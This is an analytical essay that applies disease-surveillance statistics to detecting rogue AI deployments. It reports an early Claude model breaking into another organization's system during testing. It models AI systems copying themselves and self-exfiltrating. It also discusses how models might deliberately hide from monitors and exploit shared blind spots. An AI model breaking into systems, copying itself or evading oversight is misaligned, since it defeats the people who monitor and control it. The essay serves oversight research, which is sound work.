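A monitoring system can miss a lot of traffic when collection fails. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. This affected about 50,000 people from May 2025 to April 2026, and the filters' sensitivity on that traffic was zero. The incident concerned possible misuse by people, not rogue deployments, but any monitor could fail in the same way.

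Anthropic also failed to collect all the relevant transcripts when it looked for break-ins by its own models. SecurityWeek reports that the company found three incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts had missed a batch, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The first scan therefore found three of the four known serious incidents, but its sensitivity was probably below 75%, since the wider search may have missed some too.

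A monitoring system can also be more sensitive than its detector, because the detector may have several chances to flag the same deployment. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* distinguishes the sensitivity of a single examination from the chance that a round of examinations finds at least one infected animal in a group. If a deployment uses ten accounts, and the detector has an independent 20% chance of flagging each, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. If all ten accounts behave identically, the detector may miss them all for the same reason, and the chance could be as low as 20%.

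### The CDC's checklist

Sensitivity is one of nine attributes in the CDC's guide to evaluating disease surveillance, *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001). For each attribute, the table adds a possible sign of trouble in AI monitoring.

| Attribute | Meaning | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Few steps and easy operation | A report passes through five departments before anyone acts |
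| Flexibility | Adapts to new needs at little cost | Adding a new signal takes months |
| Data quality | Complete and valid records | Many entries have no start date |
| Acceptability | People and organizations are willing to take part | Small providers ignore requests for reports |
| Sensitivity | Detects a large share of cases, and notices outbreaks | Staff miss most test deployments |
| Positive predictive value | Most reported cases are real | Investigators clear 99 of every 100 flagged accounts |
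| Representativeness | Recorded cases resemble all cases | Nearly all cases come from one developer |
| Timeliness | Little time passes between steps | Reports arrive after the agents have stopped |
| Stability | Works without failure when needed | Logging stops after a software update |

This list seems to have no direct successor. A later CDC framework supplements it for outbreak detection and focuses on how timeliness trades off against sensitivity and predictive value. The program evaluation framework from CDC (2024) updates a more general document from 1999.

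German and colleagues warn that improving one attribute of a surveillance system can harm another. A more sensitive system may produce more false alarms, and a more complicated one may discourage the people who have to report to it. Searching more also costs money. In 1983, Kentucky spent $4,299 asking for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. This found nine extra cases, at about $480 each, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more.

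An authority that only wants to follow trends can tolerate low sensitivity if it stays roughly constant. Sensitivity may be hard to keep constant for AI, because detectors, models and public awareness are all changing quickly.

### Why most alarms can be false

When cases are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 10 of them host rogue deployments. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it flags 9 of the 10 rogue accounts and about 1,000 of the 999,990 lawful ones. Only 9 of the about 1,009 alarms are real, a positive predictive value of 0.9%.

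The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* includes among its basic definitions, is

PPV = Se × *p* / [Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)]

where PPV is the positive predictive value, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and *p* is prevalence. Raising sensitivity to 100% would hardly help in this example, since 10 of 1,010 alarms would be real. Raising specificity to 99.99% would leave 9 real alarms among about 109. For half of the alarms to be real, specificity would have to be about 99.999%.

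Some monitors may already produce few false alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months and checked tens of millions of records of their work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false alarm rate would have been at most about one in 10,000. But a strict threshold can keep false alarms low while missing real cases, so the number of alerts doesn't measure how sensitive the monitor was.

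The usual remedy is to test in two stages. A quick test screens everyone, and a more careful one checks only those it flags. Laboratories do this for HIV, using a different test to confirm a positive result. Suppose the provider's second check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. About 8 of the 9 real alarms and about 10 of the 1,000 false ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. The provider does only 1,009 careful checks instead of a million.

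Requiring a case to pass both tests lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81%. The second test also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, a billing detector and an AI model that reads the same billing records might both flag a lawful company that runs agents all night. If the second test wrongly confirmed 30% of the false alarms, about 300 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 3% of the remaining alarms would be real. Asking the account holder or examining another kind of record would therefore be a better second stage than running a similar detector.

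Anthropic now uses a two-stage system in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get internet access. When it detects this behavior, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking before a person reviews the alert is reasonable here because a false alarm only interrupts a test. A cloud company would do far more damage if it shut down 1,000 lawful customers to stop 9 rogue deployments.

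### Correcting the share flagged

An authority may want to know how common a problem is without investigating every alarm. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. If *a* is the share of accounts that a detector flags, then

*a* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)

because the flags consist of true cases that the detector catches and lawful accounts that it wrongly flags. Solving for *p* gives

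*p* = (*a* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5% flags 0.6% of accounts. The estimated prevalence is (0.006 + 0.995 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.13%. In a company with 100,000 accounts, about 126 would be rogue. The detector would catch about 100 of them, and the other 500 or so of its 600 flags would be false.

If the specificity is really 99.3%, the formula gives a prevalence of −0.13%, which is impossible. The result is negative because false alarms alone should have flagged 0.7% of accounts, more than the 0.6% observed. Either the specificity is wrong for these accounts or chance produced unusually few false alarms. Setting the estimate to zero would be misleading, because the result doesn't show that there are no rogue accounts.

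So a difference of 0.2 percentage points in specificity can change the estimate from 126 accounts to a negative number. If the company tested its detector on 1,000 accounts known to be lawful and got 5 false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.2% to 1.2%, which includes the rates behind both estimates. To measure a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would need to test about 20,000 lawful accounts.

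*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity (94.1%) and specificity (96.9%), as measured in an earlier study, lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was measured in only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

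Published intervals can leave out some of this uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods treat sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for errors in both but is known to perform poorly.

The correction also becomes unstable when a detector is only slightly better than chance, because the denominator Se + Sp − 1 is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). This matters for AI monitoring because companies increasingly use one AI model to judge the work of others. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined such a judge, used to check agents that handle customers' transactions, and found a sensitivity of about 20%. If a judge like that flagged one exchange in ten, the true share of defective exchanges could be from 29%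 to 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and specificity. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity for kinds of defects rather than for individual exchanges.

Researchers can limit the damage by applying the correction only where they have no better evidence. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted limits, first counts the violations that software can verify. An AI judge then reviews the remaining runs, and the correction applies only to the judge's results. Suppose software verifies violations in 10% of runs, and the judge flags 20% of the rest with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. The corrected share among the rest is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, so the total is 10% + 0.9 × 6.7%, or 16%. Without the correction, the total would be 28%. *ScopeBench* still treats the uncorrected figure and the verified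 minimum as its main results, which is sensible when the judge's accuracy is estimated from a small pilot.

Accuracy may also differ between groups of accounts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if an AI labeler makes more mistakes on the riskiest or most widely seen content, error rates measured on a convenient test set will wrongly correct the prevalence estimate. Similarly, a rogue-account detector tested on small businesses could have a very different false-alarm rate on universities and AI companies.

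The correction therefore works best for fairly common problems, such as employees' use of unapproved tools. If 10 accounts in a million are rogue, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed specificity would shift the estimate by about 100 accounts. For cases that rare, the authority should investigate the alarms and count those that prove real.

### How far a deployment spreads before anyone finds it

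A monitoring system that eventually catches nearly every deployment may still catch most of them too late. German and colleagues describe a surveillance system for *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, in which health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then, the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. The median delay in the 2026 AI cases was much longer, at 114 days, but how much a delay matters depends on how fast the deployment grows.

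Consider a simple model of an AI system that copies itself, starting from one copy. Each copy makes new copies at a rate *r* per day, and the monitoring system finds each copy at a rate *d* per day. If *n* copies are running, new copies appear at a total rate of *nr* and detections happen at a total rate of *nd*. The chance that the next event is a detection rather than a new copy is *nd*/(*nr* + *nd*), which simplifies to *d*/(*r* + *d*) and so doesn't depend on how many copies are running.

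Let *M* be the average number of new copies made before the first detection. With probability *r*/(*r* + *d*), the next event is a new copy, which adds one to the count and leaves the same chances for whatever comes next. So

*M* = [*r*/(*r* + *d*)] × (1 + *M*)

which gives *M* = *r*/*d*.

If the number of copies doubles every 30 days, *r* is ln 2/30, or about 0.023 per day. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of detection per day, *d* is 0.001. On average, about 23 extra copies will exist when the system first detects one. If each copy used one account, a provider with a million accounts could achieve that detection rate by checking 1,250 random accounts a day with 80% sensitivity.

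The number of copies varies widely around this average. There is about a 4% chance that the system finds the original before it makes any copies, and about a 5% chance that the original makes more than 70 first. Doubling the detection rate or halving the copying rate would halve the average. Keeping the average down to one extra copy would require a detection rate of about 2.3% per day for each copy.

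Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, studied the same kind of process for outbreaks on farms and in hospitals, where infected animals or patients can also recover or leave. The AI equivalent is a copy that stops running before anyone finds it. If 2% of copies stopped each day and the number running still doubled every 30 days, their formula gives an average of about 25 copies running at the first detection, including the original. This is close to the 24 in the simple model, though more copies would have existed in total by then.

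They also show that the number of copies found at first detection is not enough to work out how fast an outbreak was growing. An authority that found 24 copies would not know whether they had spread quickly under good monitoring or slowly under poor monitoring. To tell the difference, it would also need to know when the first copy started.

Some traces appear late. A monthly bill, for example, may not reveal a new deployment for 30 days. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019) show in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* that such a lag multiplies the size at first detection by however much the deployment grows during the lag. If the number of copies doubles every 30 days, a 30-day lag raises the average size at first detection from 23 copies to about 46. If the number doubles every three days, the same lag would multiply the average by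 about 1,000, although the copies would probably run out of computers before then.

But a slower detector is sometimes the better choice. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways to find a plant disease on rhododendrons in Britain. Inspectors could see the disease about 14 days after infection and recognized 65% of infected samples. A rapid test worked after about 3 days but caught only 53%, and it cost £16 per plant, including the visit, compared with £10 for inspection. Because the disease spreads slowly, detecting it equally early with the rapid test would have cost 1.9 times as much. The test would have been cheaper only if the disease had doubled about every 12 days or faster.

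An authority faces a similar choice between cheap reviews of bills and more expensive live monitoring of accounts. It can't yet make the calculation for self-copying AI models, because no known case provides a value for *r*. The mathematical model also leaves out agents that cause harm without copying themselves. For those, an authority should measure the time from the start of the activity to each later step, such as the first alarm and the first report.

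### Measuring sensitivity

Predictive value is fairly easy to measure, because investigators only need to record how many alarms turn out to be real. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it depends on cases the system missed. There are three main ways to estimate it.

The most direct way to measure how much a monitoring system catches is to plant test cases. A company could start harmless deployments on its own systems without warning the monitoring staff, then record how far each one gets through detection and reporting. Suppose it plants 40. Of these, 36 leave a trace, the system collects traces from 30, the detector flags 24, investigators recognize 12 and the company's reporting process passes on 10. The system's sensitivity is 10 out of 40, or 25%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 41%. The biggest loss is at the investigation stage. The company can calculate the delay from the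 times recorded at each step. Staff must remove the planted deployments from the case count afterwards because they were authorized.

Many tests cover only part of a monitoring system. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarified that red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker, had tested one key component of the company's monitoring and not the full system. METR's researcher at Anthropic likewise tested the monitoring software more than what happens after an alarm. Such tests help improve a component, but their results would overstate how much the whole system catches.

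Planted tests can also be too easy or leave out the people who do badly. The 65% sensitivity of the British plant inspectors came from showing them samples of known status, which is a good design. But Mastin and colleagues used only the ten best of the 16 inspectors who took part, assuming that a real program would do the same. If an AI company made that assumption and then put its less skilled staff on the night shift, its sensitivity estimate would be too high.

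Another way to estimate sensitivity is to compare the system with an independent source, as in the audits used to estimate reporting rates. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some that they had not. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report behavior that is easy to notice, which may also be easier for a monitor to detect. And if there were only ten reports, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 69%.

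Researchers can also run a detector on records from a past incident to see when it would have raised an alarm. *Monitoring emerging pathogens using negative nucleic acid test results from endemic pathogens* did this for a pig virus that reached the United States in 2013. Before laboratories had a routine test for the new virus, veterinarians sent in samples from sick pigs to check for a similar one, and more of the results than usual came back negative. Three statistical methods would have flagged the rise four weeks before the first diagnosis.

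An AI developer could similarly run a new detector on its logs from May to July 2026 and record the first day it would have flagged the agents. The pig study suggests another signal, the number of complaints that staff investigate but can't explain. A rise in unexplained spam might have drawn attention to the RubyGems packages sooner.

Replays of past incidents tend to overstate how well a system performs, because researchers already know what happened and may report only the methods that did best. The three methods in the pig study, for example, were the best performers among those tested. In a fair replay, researchers would fix the method and its threshold in advance and include periods with no known incidents to count false alarms. Even a fair replay would cover only the kinds of incident that somebody eventually found, whereas tests with planted incidents can include kinds that nobody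 has seen yet.

### A test of a workplace detector

*Detecting Shadow AI* describes a controlled test of its program, Agent Detector, which runs on Windows computers and looks for software that both communicates with a known AI service and runs commands on the machine. The test used 12 artificial agents, 9 ordinary tasks, such as downloading and building software, and 3 AI components that were not agents. The experimenters ran everything on one laptop, five times with a standard user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

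Three of the ordinary tasks were "behavioral twins" of agents. Each ran the same script as one of the agents, with the same pattern of commands and connections, but contacted a service unrelated to AI. The experimenters compared Agent Detector with a search for known product names and with two rules based only on behavior. The table shows the results with a standard user's rights. An item counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

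| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Ordinary tasks flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior of common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules inevitably flagged all three twins, because the twins differed from agents only in the service they contacted. This is good evidence that a detector needs to identify which service a program is using. With administrator's rights, Agent Detector flagged 11 of the 12 agents and again flagged none of the ordinary tasks.

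The score was perfect, but the test had too few items to measure sensitivity or specificity precisely. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 74% to 100%. With no false alarms in 9 tasks, the true specificity could be as low as 66%, so we can't estimate from this test what share of alarms would be real in a company with thousands of computers. The experimenters had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same items, so the final results show that the corrections worked but aren't an independent test. An early version had flagged one of the ordinary tasks, and the next had missed all four agents whose AI service shared its internet addresses with unrelated services.

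Timing was an even bigger problem. Agent Detector scanned each artificial agent within seconds of its start, and most of the agents kept their connections and commands running constantly. When the experimenters scanned a more intermittent agent 40 times at random moments, the program reported it only 15 times, or 38%. In another experiment, agents kept a single connection open to a service with shared addresses. Within five minutes, the program could no longer identify the service because the computer had discarded its record of the service's name.

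In normal use, the program would scan once an hour, so its sensitivity would depend on how long an agent runs each day. If each scan had an independent 38% chance of finding an active agent, eight scans would find one that worked all day about 98% of the time. An agent that worked for five minutes a day would be active during a scan about one day in 12, so the program would have about a 3% chance of finding it on a given day.

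The choice of agents also limits what an authority can learn from the results. The program is mainly meant to catch employees who use unapproved tools in good faith, and its designers do not expect it to find agents that someone deliberately hides. In separate tests of known weaknesses, it missed all three agents, including one that had stopped before the scan. A rogue deployment that tried to avoid notice would probably resemble those three more than the 12 in the main test.

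## What it means when a search finds nothing

When a monitoring system finds no cases, how reassuring that is depends on how many places the authority checked, how likely it was to notice a case there, and how many cases there would be if there were any.

### The rule of three

Suppose an authority inspects *n* randomly chosen accounts and finds no unauthorized deployments. If a share *p* of all accounts hosts one, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper limit on the share of accounts with a deployment is therefore about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

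If 3,000 random accounts out of a million are clean, the upper limit is 0.1%, so there could still be about 1,000 deployments. To bring the limit down to 10 deployments, the authority would have to inspect about 260,000 accounts. (The rule itself gives 300,000, which is a little too high because it ignores how much of the population the authority has already checked.)

These figures assume that an inspection never misses a deployment. If inspectors miss half of them, the limit for 3,000 clean accounts doubles to 2,000. Likewise, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a drug trial reports no side effects, readers need to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

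The upper limit is also not an estimate of how many cases exist. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make those side effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire when people base later decisions on them. For example, if the upper limit were 1,000 deployments in each of six categories, an authority that planned for every limit would prepare for 6,000, although all six categories are very unlikely to be at their limits.

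The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the problem and reporting the full range of possibilities. Starting from supposed ignorance still requires choosing how to express it, and two standard ways give average estimates of about 330 and 170 deployments for the same 3,000 clean accounts.

### How veterinary authorities show that a disease is absent

Countries that export livestock often have to show that their animals are free of a disease. OIE's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), part of the World Organisation for Animal Health's international code, states that no scientific method can prove with certainty that a disease is absent. A country instead has to show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the disease affects less than a specified share of its animals. This share, called the design prevalence, is the smallest amount of disease the search is meant to detect.

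A single infected animal normally invalidates a claim that a country is free of a disease, however rare the disease is. By that standard, no country with a confirmed case could claim to be free of unauthorized AI deployments in general. The method is more useful for categories with no known cases, such as self-exfiltrated models.

A lack of reports is not enough either. The code lets a country claim to be free of a disease without a dedicated search if the disease has not occurred for at least 25 years and infected animals would probably show recognizable signs. For at least the last ten of those years, the country must also have required people to report the disease, run an early warning system and taken measures to keep the disease out. The absence of public reports of self-exfiltrated models is far from meeting this standard.

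Most countries that need a dedicated search use a method from *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007). It combines different kinds of evidence, such as farm surveys and slaughterhouse inspections, in a diagram called a scenario tree. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024), some branches divide the population into groups with different risks, others represent whether an animal is infected, and the rest represent the steps needed to detect the infection. Multiplying the probabilities along each path, then adding the results for the paths that end in detection, gives the chance of finding one infected animal.

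A tree for self-exfiltrated models could first divide them by where they run. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% would run at large compute providers, where each has an 18% chance of discovery in a year. Another 20% would run at small providers, where the chance is 5%, and the remaining 30% would run on private hardware, where it is zero. The chance of finding a given deployment in a year is then 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 10%.

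Suppose also that there would be at least 10 deployments if there were any. The chance of finding at least one of 10 is *S* = 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. This is the sensitivity of the whole search. If π is the probability that deployments exist, as judged before the search, the probability that there are none after a clean search is

(1 − π)/(1 − π*S*)

With π at 50%, the result is 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.65), or 74%. For example, if 100 of 200 countries have deployments, the search finds something in 65 of them and nothing in the other 35. It also finds nothing in the 100 countries without deployments, so 100 of the 135 clean results, or 74%, are correct.

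The formula has no term for false alarms, because the method assumes that investigators follow up every alarm until they confirm or dismiss it. An authority with 50 unresolved suspected cases therefore can't yet say that its search found nothing.

### Choosing the design prevalence

The result depends heavily on how many deployments the authority assumes there would be. The table uses the same 50% starting probability and 10% chance of finding each deployment. The last column assumes the three searches are independent and no new deployments start between them.

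| Deployments, if there are any | Sensitivity of one search | Probability of none after one clean search | After three clean searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 53% | 58% |
| 3 | 27% | 58% | 72% |
| 10 | 65% | 74% | 96% |
| 30 | 96% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

For an infectious disease, there can be a biological reason to choose a particular design prevalence. *Freedom from Infection* (Stresman, Cameron and Drakeley, 2017) suggests setting it for malaria below the level at which the parasite can keep spreading, because the disease should die out by itself if its true prevalence stays below that level. AI deployments have no such level, because one copy of a model can keep running without making another as long as it has a computer. An authority that assumes "at least 10 if any" therefore needs a reason to think so.

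How strongly a search that finds nothing suggests absence can depend on how common the target is assumed to be if present. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) used a scenario tree to estimate the probability that Sweden was free of a fox tapeworm that can cause a deadly disease in people. Between 2000 and 2009, Sweden examined almost 3,000 foxes, along with pigs, wild boars and other animals, and found no infections. The estimated probability was 99% with a design prevalence of 1% for foxes, which assumes that at least 1% of foxes would be infected if the parasite were present. With a design prevalence of 0.05%, the probability fell to 54%.

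According to *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden*, the parasite then turned up in a fox shot in 2010. A national survey found it in 3 of 2,985 foxes, or about 0.1%. It might have arrived after 2009, but the three foxes came from different regions, which suggests it had been there for some time. If so, the 99% figure was right for a prevalence of 1% but misleading to anyone who took "free" literally. The rule of three would have been a useful warning, since about 3,000 foxes that test negative can't exclude a prevalence of 0.1%, even if every test is perfect.

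The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. An authority that began 90% sure that deployments existed would be only 24% sure of their absence after the same clean search. With enough good evidence, the starting probability can become unimportant. When Wahlström and colleagues lowered the starting probability of infection from 50% to 20%, the probability that Sweden was free of infection rose from 53% to 82% for 2000 but did not change for 2009. Evidence about AI deployments is probably closer to Sweden's in 2000, so the starting probability is likely to matter.

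### Why confidence fades

A search that finds nothing is evidence only about the period it covered. New deployments can start the next day, especially if a developer has just released a more capable model or weakened its security. The veterinary method accounts for this by raising the estimated probability of infection before each new search. If *q* is the probability after one search that deployments exist, and *i* is the probability that new ones have started since, the probability before the next search is *q* + *i* − *qi*.

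Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that 10 new deployments start. Without further searches, the 74% probability of absence falls to 59% after one year and 47% after two. If the authority repeats its search every year and finds nothing each time, the probability rises to 81% after the second search and 84% after the third, but never exceeds about 87%. Four equally good searches a year would raise this limit to about 97%.

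Meletis and colleagues consider *i* almost impossible to estimate from data because too few similar introductions have happened, so its value is mostly a judgment. Estimating it is even harder for self-exfiltrated models, since there are no known introductions and *i* probably changes with each new model.

Negative results go out of date as AI models change, which affects slow methods most. In an example from Stresman and colleagues, a clinic has a 5% chance of detecting each malaria infection in its area. Reaching 99% confidence that there were fewer than three infections would take three years of monthly reports without a case, and reaching it for fewer than two would take five years. Developers release several generations of AI models in five years, so finding nothing in the first year would be little evidence about the latest models.

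### Blind spots that every sensor shares

The 65% sensitivity is based on the assumption that each of the 10 deployments had an independent chance of being found. But copies of one model might all run in the same kind of place. If there is a 50% chance that all 10 are somewhere the authority's sensors can't detect them, the sensitivity falls to 33%, and the probability of absence after a search that finds nothing falls from 74% to 60%.

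Repeating the search barely helps, because 50 of the 100 imaginary countries with deployments have them in the blind spot, where no number of searches will find them. The probability of absence can therefore never rise above 100/150, or 67%. After three clean searches, an authority that ignored the blind spot would calculate 96%, when the correct figure is 66%.

Nigeria had a similar blind spot while trying to eliminate polio. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) applied the veterinary method to two long periods in which Nigeria found no wild poliovirus. Nigeria looked for the virus in children with sudden paralysis and in wastewater. The researchers estimated that, together, these two systems had only a 5% to 9% chance of detecting the virus in a given month if it was present at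 the design prevalence. After 23 months without a detection, they estimated an 85% probability that the virus was absent.

In 2016, doctors found four cases of wild polio in Borno, a state in northeastern Nigeria where insurgents controlled large areas. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that two of the children came from families who had left places that health workers could not reach. According to *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict*, the virus belonged to lineages last detected in 2011, so it had circulated unnoticed for five years.

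*Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that health services and disease surveillance had "virtually stopped" in areas held by insurgents. Both ways of finding poliovirus depend on access, because someone has to go to a place to examine a child or collect wastewater. Yet most districts in the country were reporting far more cases of paralysis than the official target required, so the usual measure of surveillance quality did little to reveal the gap. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* reports that many people in the polio program had believed the unreachable populations were too small and scattered to keep the virus circulating.

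The error in an earlier model was more serious. Nightingale and colleagues report that, using data up to March 2015, the model gave an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated. It also gave a probability of more than 99% that a case would appear by the end of that year if the virus persisted. The virus did persist, but no case appeared until July 2016.

An 85% probability of being free of the virus should be wrong about one time in seven, so the 2016 cases don't refute the newer method. The method also gave a 98% probability by August 2020, when the authorities certified that Nigeria had eliminated the virus, and surveillance had found no more wild poliovirus. But this is a small test, covering one country and two periods, and the researchers knew both outcomes when they chose their assumptions. They found that a design prevalence ten times higher would have made the country look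 free by mid-2015.

For AI, the equivalent of the unreachable districts could be private hardware, or compute providers in countries that don't cooperate. Adding sensors at providers that already cooperate would do little to find deployments there, just as testing more wastewater in Lagos would do little to find infections in the unreachable districts.

### When an AI system might hide on purpose

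The main objection to using these methods for AI is that a capable model, unlike a pathogen, might read the surveillance plan and use it to evade detection. Past detection rates would then not predict future ones, and a figure such as 65% would have no sound basis.

Pathogens don't plan, but they can evolve to evade tests. The most widely used rapid tests for malaria look for a protein that some parasites no longer make. People with those parasites can test negative and go untreated, which helps the parasites spread where doctors rely on the tests. In 2006, Swedish researchers looked into an unexpected fall in chlamydia cases in one county. They found that the fall was partly due to the county's test, which looked for a piece of DNA that one strain lacked. Laboratories elsewhere that used a different test could still detect that strain.

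This precedent is useful to an authority whose case count suddenly drops, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A helpful mutation in a pathogen arises by chance and takes many infections to spread, whereas a model could change its behavior after reading one document, and every copy of it could change at the same time.

It is less certain whether models can hide well in practice. METR found agents weak at stealth in early 2026, but developers have released more capable models since then. The objection also requires only a reasonable chance that a model can hide, which would be rash to rule out.

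A detection rate measured on careless agents may be far too high for careful ones, so it should not go into the formula unchanged. However, if the sensitivity were zero, the formula would leave the probability of absence at its starting value of 50%. A clean search can't make absence less likely, but it does harm when people overestimate its sensitivity and become less vigilant.

Deliberate hiding has the same effect on the calculation as a shared blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that any deployments that exist can hide from every sensor. After a clean search, the probability that none exist is again 60%. But if deployments do exist, the chance that they can hide from every sensor has risen from 50% to about 75%, because the search would probably have found the others. Any deployments that a clean search missed are therefore likely to be the more worrying ones.

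Detection rates can also fall when no model is hiding anything. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge of them check their work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. An authority would therefore need to keep remeasuring how sensitive its searches are.

### What limits a model that hides

A hidden model still needs processors, memory and electricity, and these needs grow with the number of copies. Hiding 10,000 copies is therefore much harder than hiding one, which is a good reason to expect to notice a very large deployment. A small one could still go unnoticed, because a model can use a processor in plain view without anyone knowing that the use is unauthorized.

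An authority can also make its searches unpredictable, as anti-doping agencies do when they test athletes without notice. Suppose it secretly picks a random 10% of all accounts to inspect each month, and a thorough inspection finds half of the deployments it checks, even when they are trying to hide. Each deployment on any of the accounts then has at least a 5% chance of being found each month, and at least a 46% chance over a year. Knowing the plan wouldn't help the model, because the plan doesn't reveal which accounts will be inspected next. These minimums would no longer hold if the model could learn the selection in advance, or if it were better at hiding than the deployments used to measure the 50% detection rate.

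Different kinds of sensor help for a similar reason. If three sensors each miss half of all deployments, and their misses are unrelated, only one deployment in eight escapes all three.

The authority can then base its public claim on the worst result it considers plausible instead of the average. Suppose it plants test deployments instructed to avoid discovery and finds each one only 2% of the time instead of 10%. The sensitivity for 10 deployments drops to 18%, and the probability of absence after a clean search drops from 74% to 55%. Publishing both probabilities would be more honest than publishing 74% alone. But 55% is the worst case only for models about as capable as the ones tested, and tests on today's models can't set a firm minimum for much more capable ones.

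The objection therefore rules out any claim that relies on one fixed detection rate, but not conditional claims. An authority could reasonably say that it would probably have found 1,000 copies of a model no better at hiding than those it tested, but not that it would probably have found one copy of a model better at hiding than any of them.

### Accounting for material instead of searching for cases

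Nuclear inspectors have dealt with deliberate concealment for decades, and they rely more on accounting for nuclear material than on searching for bombs. Under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), governments declare their nuclear material and inspectors check that it is all still there. For each period, they take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a new measurement. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for".

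The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, because that is roughly enough to make a bomb. This figure serves the same purpose as a design prevalence, and it has a physical basis that "10 deployments" lacks. Measurement error still limits what inspectors can detect. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity.

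Processors are the closest equivalent in AI, since they are countable physical objects. Suppose a country has bought a million processors suitable for large models, and inspectors can locate 990,000. If one running copy of a model needs eight processors, the missing 10,000 could run at most 1,250 copies at a time, however well the copies are hidden. But an unauthorized model could also be running on the 990,000 processors that inspectors have located. Many smaller models also run on ordinary gaming computers, which are too numerous to track.

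Model weights are much harder to account for than plutonium, because copying a model leaves the original intact and nothing goes missing. A developer could instead account for the data leaving its network. If a model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the developer can explain all but 50 gigabytes of the data that has left since training, a complete copy probably hasn't left over the network. This method can't work for open-weight models, because anyone may download them.

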